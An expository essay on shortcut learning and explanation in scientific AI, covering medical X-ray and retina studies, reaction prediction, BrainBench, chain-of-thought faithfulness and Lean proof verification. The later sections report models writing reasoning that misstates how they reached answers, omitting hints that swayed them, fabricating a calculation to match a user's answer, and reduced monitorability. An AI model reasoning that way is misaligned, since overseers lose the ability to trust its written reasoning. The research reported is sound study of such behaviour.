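Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Erasing the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from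 those taken in its emergency department, and it made no mistakes. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital too

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half their predictive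 performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although all the Spanish images came from one region.

A model's performance can drop at a new hospital even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. Scientific publications tend to print X-rays in which the disease is obvious, whereas the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and some may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

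Attribution maps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the images and the patients' shoulders. Such maps are weak evidence on their own, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

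The networks may also have used some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive ones. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect.

Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the drain. Such a network would do well at any hospital that uses drains, but it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray passed through the body, even at hospitals they were not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, recognising men would help at both. They conclude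 that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared at new hospitals, but they showed only that shortcuts could have contributed to the other half, so I would treat "a minority" as plausible rather than established.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason. It adds that more data does not necessarily help, but better-chosen data may. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to separate positive from negative images using only a suspected shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. They succeeded on COVIDx, an early public data set made by computer scientists, and failed on three data sets curated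 by medical professionals. This test can be run before anyone trains a diagnostic model on the data, but a data set on which the networks fail may still contain a shortcut that nobody thought to look for.

### The right product for the wrong reason

Chemists have found a similar problem in a model that doesn't use images. The Molecular Transformer treats predicting a reaction as translation, turning a line of text that describes the starting materials into one that describes the product. On reactions from American patents, its top prediction is correct 90.4% of the time. Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021), in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, examined whether the model bases its predictions on the chemistry.

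Kovács and colleagues tested a model that predicts reaction products on Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches a new group of atoms to benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. If the ring already carries a group, the new one can go next to it, two places away (the meta position) or directly opposite (para). Chemists can usually predict which, because the first group changes how electrons are distributed around the ring. Fluorine directs the new group to the para position, and the model correctly predicted a para product. But integrated gradients, an attribution method, attributed almost none of the prediction to the fluorine. When the researchers replaced the fluorine with groups that direct to the meta position, the model still predicted para. A model that always predicted para would have been right for 98% of such reactions in the training data.

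They then trained the model on artificial data to test whether it could learn the rule. With equal numbers of meta and para reactions, it soon predicted the two about equally often. With nine para reactions for every meta one, it kept some of the bias even after long training, and with a hundred to one it never learned to predict a meta product. The failure therefore came from the data rather than the model's design.

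Much of the headline accuracy probably also depended on having very similar molecules in both the training and the test data. Medicinal chemists often patent whole series of similar molecules, so a random split of the reactions puts members of the same series on both sides. When the researchers kept products above a certain similarity on the same side, accuracy fell to 80.9%, and with a stricter limit to 74.6%. The accuracy of a second model, which represents molecules as graphs instead of text, fell from 85.6% to 69.3%. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the new split also brought a wider variety of reactions into the test data.

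The same model seems to have learned some real chemistry. In epoxidation, an oxygen atom joins a carbon–carbon double bond, and in a molecule with two such bonds, the oxygen tends to join the one with more electrons. The model chose the correct bond, though only by a narrow margin, and the attributions gave more weight to the two methyl groups that chemists hold responsible for this tendency. It also got two more examples from the literature right, including one with a reagent that appeared only 14 times in its training data. So whether the Molecular Transformer uses a shortcut depends on the reaction.

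### Reading a patient's sex from the eye

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell from a photograph of the retina whether a patient is male or female. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) reported a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97. The researchers trained their models on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two independent groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. Attribution maps most often highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps did not show how these features differed between men and women.

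A hospital's mark is an unlikely explanation, since the same clinics photograph both men and women. But some eye diseases may be more common in one sex, and a network might detect those. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues therefore used only healthy eyes when they tried to identify the features responsible, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a much smaller network on about 3,300 images, and it scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They then studied its attribution maps and images altered to make its answer more strongly male or female. Making an image more "male" added thick, vessel-like tubes.

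From these pictures, the researchers identified 14 possible differences to measure, such as the size of the optic disc and the number of branches in the vessels. Nine held up in 100 new images, and five of those held up in 400 more after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In men, the area around the optic disc was darker, and the vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina.

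The second round of testing showed that the first had greatly exaggerated the differences. For the number of branches, the gap between men and women shrank from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. The largest of the five final differences was 0.30 standard deviations. With bell-shaped distributions, a gap of that size would let someone shown one male and one female eye pick the male one about 58% of the time. Combining all five features would raise this only to about 65% even if they were independent, and they almost certainly aren't, because three describe the same network of vessels.

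After about 15 minutes of training on the features, 26 ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% at this task, and 31 people with no experience of retinal images did equally well. The training included 50 practice pairs with answers, so participants may have learned cues that nobody had named. Delavari and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt that combined clinical measurements and reached 77.9% accuracy, but it tested about 40 measurements on the same images without correcting for multiple comparisons. The retinal signal appears to be real, but only five small parts of it have names, and most of what allows a network to reach 0.97 is still unnamed.

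### Applying the tests to a new case

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports a result that could reflect either a shortcut or a missed signal. A radiologist had originally marked 38 X-rays as normal, although laboratory tests confirmed that the patients had COVID-19. The model flagged 17 of them, while most of the radiologists in the study saw nothing. The model might have detected early disease too faint for people to see. But it could also have flagged X-rays with normal lungs if it had learned to recognise something else, such as the type of scanner used for suspected COVID-19 patients.

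A good start would be to test the model at other hospitals with other scanners. If it stopped flagging such patients there, it was probably using a shortcut. If it still flagged them, the question would remain open, for the reason the drain example shows.

Researchers can also remove a suspected cue, either by covering part of the image or by retraining the model so that it cannot use the cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used retraining. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the direction can be related to how ill the patient is. The researchers trained a pneumonia classifier to be accurate while preventing a competing model from working out the direction from its predictions. It did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary classifier, which suggests that the ordinary classifier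 had used the direction as a shortcut. But removing a cue related to illness may also remove some useful information.

Researchers would learn more from an independent measurement. If CT scans of the 17 patients showed damage in the places that the model relied on, and scans of healthy patients did not, the signal would be hard to dismiss. The retinal study checked its nine promising differences by measurement, and four failed. In chemistry, quantum-mechanical calculations can serve a similar purpose. *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* describes them as highly accurate but too slow for routine use on large numbers of reactions.

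A causal explanation of why a cue should predict the answer also lets people predict when the cue should stop working. Chemists knew why fluorine directs a new group to the para position, so they knew which replacements should change the product, and the model failed that test. Medicine often lacks such a precise explanation. For models that predict heart disease from the retina, *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* says that researchers still need to establish the causal relationship between the image features and the disease. The lack of an explanation is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the signal is false, since people couldn't explain the sex differences in the retina either.

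### Artefacts that are still useful

According to one argument in the philosophy of science, some predictive patterns are artefacts. They arise from the way an instrument or a method of analysis interacts with the world, and are neither natural features of the world nor random noise. Scientists can sometimes use them.

The argument began with adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. In a well-known case, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, labelled each with the network's wrong answer, and trained a second network only on these images. The second network could then classify ordinary photographs correctly, so the patterns that people could not see must have carried information about what was in the pictures.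 A critic objected that the first network had learned from correct labels and had passed its knowledge on. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that it could only have done so through the invisible patterns.

Such patterns might be real features that human eyes miss, just as many birds see colours in one another's feathers that people cannot. But they might also be artefacts, and a standard example from mathematics shows how an artefact can be informative. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding sine waves together. For a signal that jumps between −1 and 1, the sum of the first $n$ waves is

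$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the jump, this sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The original signal has no such peak, yet the peak reliably marks where the jump is. In a heartbeat recording, the peak could help a doctor separate the phases of the beat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous.

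One proposed check is to analyse the same data with models of different designs, because a pattern they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. This would not have exposed the shortcuts described above, which were in the data, where any model could learn them. The simpler COVID-19 networks had the same gap in performance between hospitals as the larger ones, and both chemistry models lost accuracy when the near-twins were removed from their tests.

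The main objection to relying on artefacts is that they fail when conditions change. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, because somebody changes the conditions on purpose. The objection is weaker when people know where an artefact comes from. A train's horn seems to change pitch as it passes, which could mislead a listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast rain is moving, because physicists know how the shift depends on speed. Engineers likewise traced the checkerboard patterns in some computer-generated images to one operation in the networks that made them, and could then predict and reduce the patterns. Nobody has yet traced most of what a network uses to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, so it is hard to predict which new camera would make it fail.

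## Do language models that out-predict neuroscientists work as neuroscientists do?

Neuroscientists have no formula for predicting an experiment's result, so they rely on what they know of a large and often inconsistent literature, and on judgement that may be hard to put into words. Language models train on far more of that literature than any person could read. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with neuroscientists on a test called BrainBench, and the models did much better. It is harder to tell whether the models made their predictions in the same way as the neuroscientists.

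### Choosing between two results

Each of BrainBench's 200 items starts from a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstract. A neuroscientist kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The new version had to be factually wrong but still coherent, so one change sometimes required others later in the abstract.

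The researchers analysed answers from 171 neuroscientists, who had ten years' experience on average. Most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty. Each participant saw six of the items, picked the version they thought was real, and rated their confidence and their expertise in the topic. The researchers discarded answers from people who recognised the study.

The models did not see the two versions side by side or answer in words. A computer fed each version to the model separately and recorded the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) after reading the ones before it. From these probabilities it calculated the perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. For a text $X$ with $t$ tokens, this is

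$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence. In the published illustration, version A has a perplexity of 1.459 and version B 2.173. The model therefore gave A's tokens a typical probability of 0.69 and B's 0.46, so it chose A, with a confidence of 0.714.

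Real gaps are probably much smaller, because the two versions share most of their words. In a 250-token abstract with a perplexity of 10, replacing one token with another that is a tenth as likely raises the perplexity only to 10.09 if the other probabilities stay the same.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The experts' score rose to 66.2% when only the 20% of answers with the highest self-rated expertise were counted. But even those answers included ratings of around 50 out of 100, so most of the experts were judging work outside their own specialism. The models beat a typical neuroscientist on a typical abstract, but they might not beat the few people who work on the question that abstract addresses.

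### Had the models seen the abstracts before?

A model might choose the real abstract only because it was in its training data. To check for this, the researchers divided each text's score under zlib, a standard compression program, by its perplexity. Zlib has no training data, so if a text compresses poorly under zlib but the model predicts it well, the model may have memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed signs of memorisation, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

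This check can't detect everything in a model's training data. The developers of Galactica, one of the models, disclosed its sources, and articles in its training data scored much like articles outside it. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store articles that appear only once in training as general patterns. That may be right, but a BrainBench abstract could still have been in the training data without the check revealing it.

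More reassuringly, the training data for Llama 2, Falcon and Galactica ended in 2022, before the journal published the abstracts, although preprints of some studies might have appeared earlier. If preprints had helped, the models should have done better on abstracts from early 2023 than on those from late 2023, but they did not.

In the most convincing check, the researchers trained GPT-2, an old and small design, from scratch on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022, excluding preprints and the BrainBench items. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and the largest, with 774 million, scored 72%. A model can therefore beat the experts without having memorised the abstracts. The larger models' higher score of 81.4% could come from their size or their broader training data. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 82.5%, which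 the researchers credit to the quality of its training data.

### What information do the models use?

When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences containing the altered results, accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they surrounded the results with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models therefore use both general information about the subfield and information specific to the study. The researchers conclude that the models combine the results with the background and methods, as an expert would have to.

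The surrounding text may also contain clues that require no neuroscience. If an editor reverses a finding but overlooks a later phrase that depends on it, a model could pick the right version by detecting the small inconsistency. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 100 extra items, and their instructions list mistakes of this kind from earlier attempts, such as edits that contradicted the conclusion. People and GPT-4 checked all the items, which should have removed the obvious cases.

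A more direct test would be to change the method described in an abstract and check whether the model's preferred result changes too. For example, a researcher could change silencing a brain region to stimulating it. An expert would often expect the opposite result, and a model that used the method as an expert does should switch its choice too.

### Do they find the same items hard?

Luo and colleagues also compared which items were difficult for models and for people. They ranked the items by difficulty, using the share of experts who answered correctly and, for each model, how far the altered version's perplexity exceeded the original's. They calculated the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.75 between two models, but only 0.15 between a model and the experts.

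These figures exaggerate the difference, because the experts' ranking is very noisy. Luo and colleagues had 1,011 expert answers for 200 items, about five per item. An item that 60% of neuroscientists would get right could easily receive two correct answers out of five, or five out of five.

The size of this effect depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. If the true share of experts who would answer correctly has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across items, about a third of the variation in the experts' scores would reflect real differences in difficulty, and the rest would be chance. Even a model that ranked the items' difficulty perfectly would correlate with those scores at only about 0.6, and the observed 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.25. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the true correlation would be about 0.35. So noise probably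 hides some of the agreement, but it is unlikely to hide a close match.

The models' rankings have no such noise, because a model gives a text the same perplexity every time. The models' rankings may also agree for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. For instance, an item in which the editor changed many words will tend to have a large perplexity gap for every model. Both correlations were higher on the items that GPT-4 wrote, at 0.83 between models and 0.27 between models and experts, although these items had about the same number of expert answers each.

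Even a true correlation of 0.25 would not show that models and experts reason differently. Someone who studies memory and someone who studies spinal injury will find different abstracts hard, though they may approach the task the same way. The low correlation could reflect what the models have read rather than how they use it.

### Training on reversed text

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, tried to test whether success on BrainBench depends on processing language as people do. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience publications. One set of models was trained on the normal text, and the other on the text with its letters in reverse order, so that "neuron" became "noruen" and each article began with its last letter. They reversed the BrainBench items in the same way for the second set.

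The reversed models did slightly better on BrainBench than the normal models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The largest models in both sets beat the experts. The reversed models had higher perplexities, meaning they predicted their texts less well, but they could still tell real results from altered ones. Across both sets, the models' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.69 with one another and 0.09 with the experts' rankings. The correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.13 for the normal models and 0.05 for the reversed ones.

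Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that transformers are general pattern learners that can use any input with enough predictive structure, and that their success with language is not good evidence of human-like mechanisms. The second conclusion seems right, because nobody would expect people to learn to read neuroscience text written backwards letter by letter from exposure alone. A model that does so is not learning to read as people do.

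But the experiment provides much less evidence about how the models use neuroscience once they have learned to read. Reversing a text removes no information from it. If studies of the hippocampus usually report effects on memory, that pattern is still there in the reversed text. A scientist who reads papers in Japanese and one who reads them in English see different symbols, yet they may reason about the brain in the same way. The two sets of GPT-2 models could likewise share a strategy for judging results, whether or not that strategy resembles an expert's.

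The test for a difference in accuracy was also weak. It used only three sizes of model, each trained in two directions, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. Its F statistic, which compares the effect of direction with the leftover variation, was 2.77, but with so few models it needed to exceed 18.5 to be significant. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not good evidence that the accuracies were equal.

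The difference between 0.13 and 0.05 was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but probably did not warrant much confidence. The significance test checked whether the gap was consistent across the three model sizes. It did not account for chance in the experts' answers, which were the same for all the models. With 200 items, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, nearly as large as the gap.

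### What happened when the researchers corrected the experiment

The same three researchers and a new collaborator later found mistakes in the set-up. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first proves that a text's perplexity should not depend on reading order if the model has learned the true probabilities.

The reason is that the probability of a whole text is the same whichever end one starts from. Suppose that 40% of the two-word phrases in some collection begin with "cell", and that 30% of those end with "death". The probability of "cell death" is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Reading backwards, if 15% of the phrases end with "death" and 80% of those begin with "cell", it is 0.15 × 0.8, which is again 0.12. The proof extends this to texts of any length and to any fixed order. For tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ in an order $\sigma$,

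$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_{\sigma(i)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(i-1)}\big) = P(x_1, \ldots, x_n),$$

and perplexity depends only on the right-hand side and the number of tokens.

The 2024 experiment had not met the conditions for this comparison. It left out the marker for the start of a text, so the forward models did not predict the text's first token and the backward models did not predict its last. It also split the reversed text into different tokens from the original. Luo and colleagues fixed both problems and trained 27 new GPT-2 models. They used three model sizes and three reading orders (forward, backward and a fixed shuffle), and trained each combination from three random starting points.

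Forward and backward models again did about equally well on BrainBench (p = 0.19), and the gap in their agreement with the experts disappeared. The table gives the average correlation in difficulty for each comparison.

| Models and items | Between models | Between models and experts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 published models, 200 items by neuroscientists | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 15 published models, 100 items by GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
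| GPT-2 in 2024, letters reversed | 0.69 | 0.13 forward, 0.05 backward |
| GPT-2 in 2025, tokens reversed | 0.74 | 0.12 forward, 0.10 backward |

Luo and colleagues attribute the change to their corrections. But the new experiment also used a milder reversal, which reversed the order of the tokens but not the letters within each token. Some of the change could come from that, or from chance.

The shuffled models suggest that transformers don't learn equally well from all structured input. A fixed shuffle keeps all the information in a text, just as a reversal does, but the shuffled models had much higher perplexities than the forward and backward models. Reversing a text keeps words that belong together next to each other, whereas shuffling scatters them. The forward and backward models both paid most attention to tokens that were very close or very far away, while the shuffled models developed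 a different pattern. So GPT-2 has an inductive bias that suits forward and reversed text better than shuffled text. The researchers could not test the shuffled models on BrainBench because the shuffle rearranges a fixed length of text, and many abstracts are too short to fill it.

Forward and backward models also differed from each other. Their perplexities correlated at more than 0.99 across texts, but the forward models' were consistently a little lower, and the gap grew with model size. The internal representations of the two kinds of model also became less alike in the later layers.

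### Can an expert still help a better model?

If models and experts make different mistakes, combining their judgements should beat either alone. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this with three Llama 2 chat models and 503 expert answers to the items that GPT-4 had written. They estimated the probability that the first version of an abstract is the real one as

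$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}.$$

Here $x_H$ is the expert's confidence, positive if the expert chose the first version and negative if the second, and $x_M$ is the same for the model. The weights $\beta$ are estimated from the other items and set how much each judge's confidence counts. For example, suppose the weights are 0.02 for the expert and 10 for the model, and $\beta_0$ is zero. If the expert chooses the first version with a confidence of 80 and the model chooses the second with a perplexity gap of 0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and $p$ is 0.65, so the combined answer is the expert's choice. If the model's gap were 0.3, $p$ would fall to 0.20 and the combined answer would be the model's choice.

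Adding an expert improved every team, whether it had one, two or three models, even though each model was more accurate than the experts. The improvement depended on the experts' confidence. They were right 82% of the time when their confidence was high and 63% when it was low. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and counted only the choices, adding an expert no longer helped reliably.

The researchers deliberately chose models that were not the best available, and items on which the models' lead was smaller, because a judge who is nearly always right gains little from a partner. These choices made a benefit more likely, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

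The experts' contribution shows that their answers contain some information that the models' perplexities miss. Experts and models might still use the same strategy. Both might judge the same kind of evidence imperfectly, with errors that partly cancel out when their judgments are combined, just as two thermometers of the same design give a better reading together than either does alone.

### Newer models and other sciences

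The original comparison used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models can be hard to add because the method requires the probability of every token in a given text. Luo and colleagues could calculate these probabilities because they had the models' parameters, which many companies do not release.

*SciPredict* (2026), a more recent test, consists of 405 tasks based on recent experiments in 33 areas of physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. These scores would be far worse than guessing on BrainBench, so the tasks must be of a different kind, and the two tests' percentages aren't comparable. But the models didn't have the large lead over experts that they had on BrainBench, since only some frontier models did better than the experts and others did worse.

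In *SciPredict*, the models' confidence also did little to indicate whether they were right. Their accuracy stayed at about 20% however confident they were, and it was no higher for outcomes they judged predictable without running the experiment. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the gap in perplexity was large. The two benchmarks cover different sciences and tasks, and they may also measure confidence differently. Luo and colleagues had warned that asking a model for its judgement in words can be less reliable than calculating it from the model's probabilities.

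## When a system writes out its reasoning, is that how it reached the answer?

The models tested on BrainBench wrote nothing, and the researchers inferred their choices from probabilities. Many of the strongest scientific systems of 2026, however, are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The computation that produced this text may have followed different steps from the ones written, even though the text looks like a strategy that anyone can read. In mathematics, a model often also produces a result, such as a proof, that people can check without knowing how the model found it.

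### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They identified features inside the model and followed how these activated one another. For 36 + 59, they found that the model used two routes in parallel.

One route estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105), so any estimate between 90 and 100 is close enough to identify 95.

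Neither route carries a one. A child at school adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by getting sums right, and nothing in its training forced the explanation to match the method.

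The model's method is partly human-like, since people also memorise the sums of single digits and can estimate a total. It is also human-interpretable, because a person can use it to predict mistakes. For example, an estimate of 88 would lead to the answer 85. A child who forgot to carry would also write 85, but forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low, whereas a bad estimate could also produce 105.

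The researchers tested part of this account by replacing one table entry with another. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the entry to add. Their method misses some of the computation, particularly how the model decides which words to attend to, so the model may also reach the answer in other ways.

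Other models may add differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that the models it studied look only one digit ahead to predict a carry. In 147 + 255, for example, a model that writes the first digit of the answer first must predict whether the tens will carry. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the ones do, and a model that looks no further than the tens cannot determine this. The models failed where carries depended on one another in this way.

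An explanation that a model gives after answering can also match how it reached the answer. The Anthropic team described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and a headache, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description had not named the condition, but features representing it were active inside the model before it answered. These features influenced the answer, because when the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about a poor appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

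### When the words are part of the computation

In the addition study, the model explained its answer only after giving it, but reasoning written before an answer can contribute to it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence for each token. But each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. A long calculation may be impossible for the model without writing out the steps.

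Even then, the text can misrepresent where a step came from. The Anthropic team gave the same model a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and found that it did work out the square root of 64. A second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate, multiplied by 5. The user claimed to have already worked out an answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found that inside the network it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

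In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints, using pairs of questions that could not both have the same answer, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time, on 13% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

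Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable on one test and almost perfect on the other. The results may differ because the first test counted only cases in which something had demonstrably swayed the model, while the second counted every pair, and most pairs probably gave the model no reason to invent an argument. Leaving out a hint is also different from making up a step, since the rest of the reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. Neither test measured how much of a long scientific argument a model depended on, and newer models may behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people can learn less about what it is doing by reading its reasoning.

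### What a Lean proof certifies

A valid proof stays valid no matter how it was found, whereas a network that diagnoses pneumonia by recognising the hospital may fail at a different one.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If the computer accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they had in mind.

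Lean checks only the proof in the file, which may not be the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple theorem, that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and says that both factors are at least zero. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original proof would have been wrong, although the theorem is true.

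Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model spent about 88 hours on the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

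One step in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, written $N^{-1}F$, in terms of a given function $F$. The paper and the Lean file give different bounds:

$$\text{paper: } \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \leq C_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \leq K_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it takes into account. Controlling $m$ derivatives of the solution requires $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ in the paper and $m+5$ in the Lean file, so Lean has verified a weaker statement. The two also give different bounds, using different arguments, in a step concerning the fluid's pressure.

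Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean file contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a computer has checked one proof and people can try to read the other, which nobody has yet shown to be sound.

The three researchers also prove that no computer program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into a formal language, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than problems known to be beyond any program. The proof applies to methods meant to work on all texts, so mathematicians can still compare one paper with its Lean file, though the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take them a long time.

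### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

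Within a day of releasing the papers, OpenAI had withdrawn three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a plus or minus sign wrong, which invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

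Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had been formally verified.

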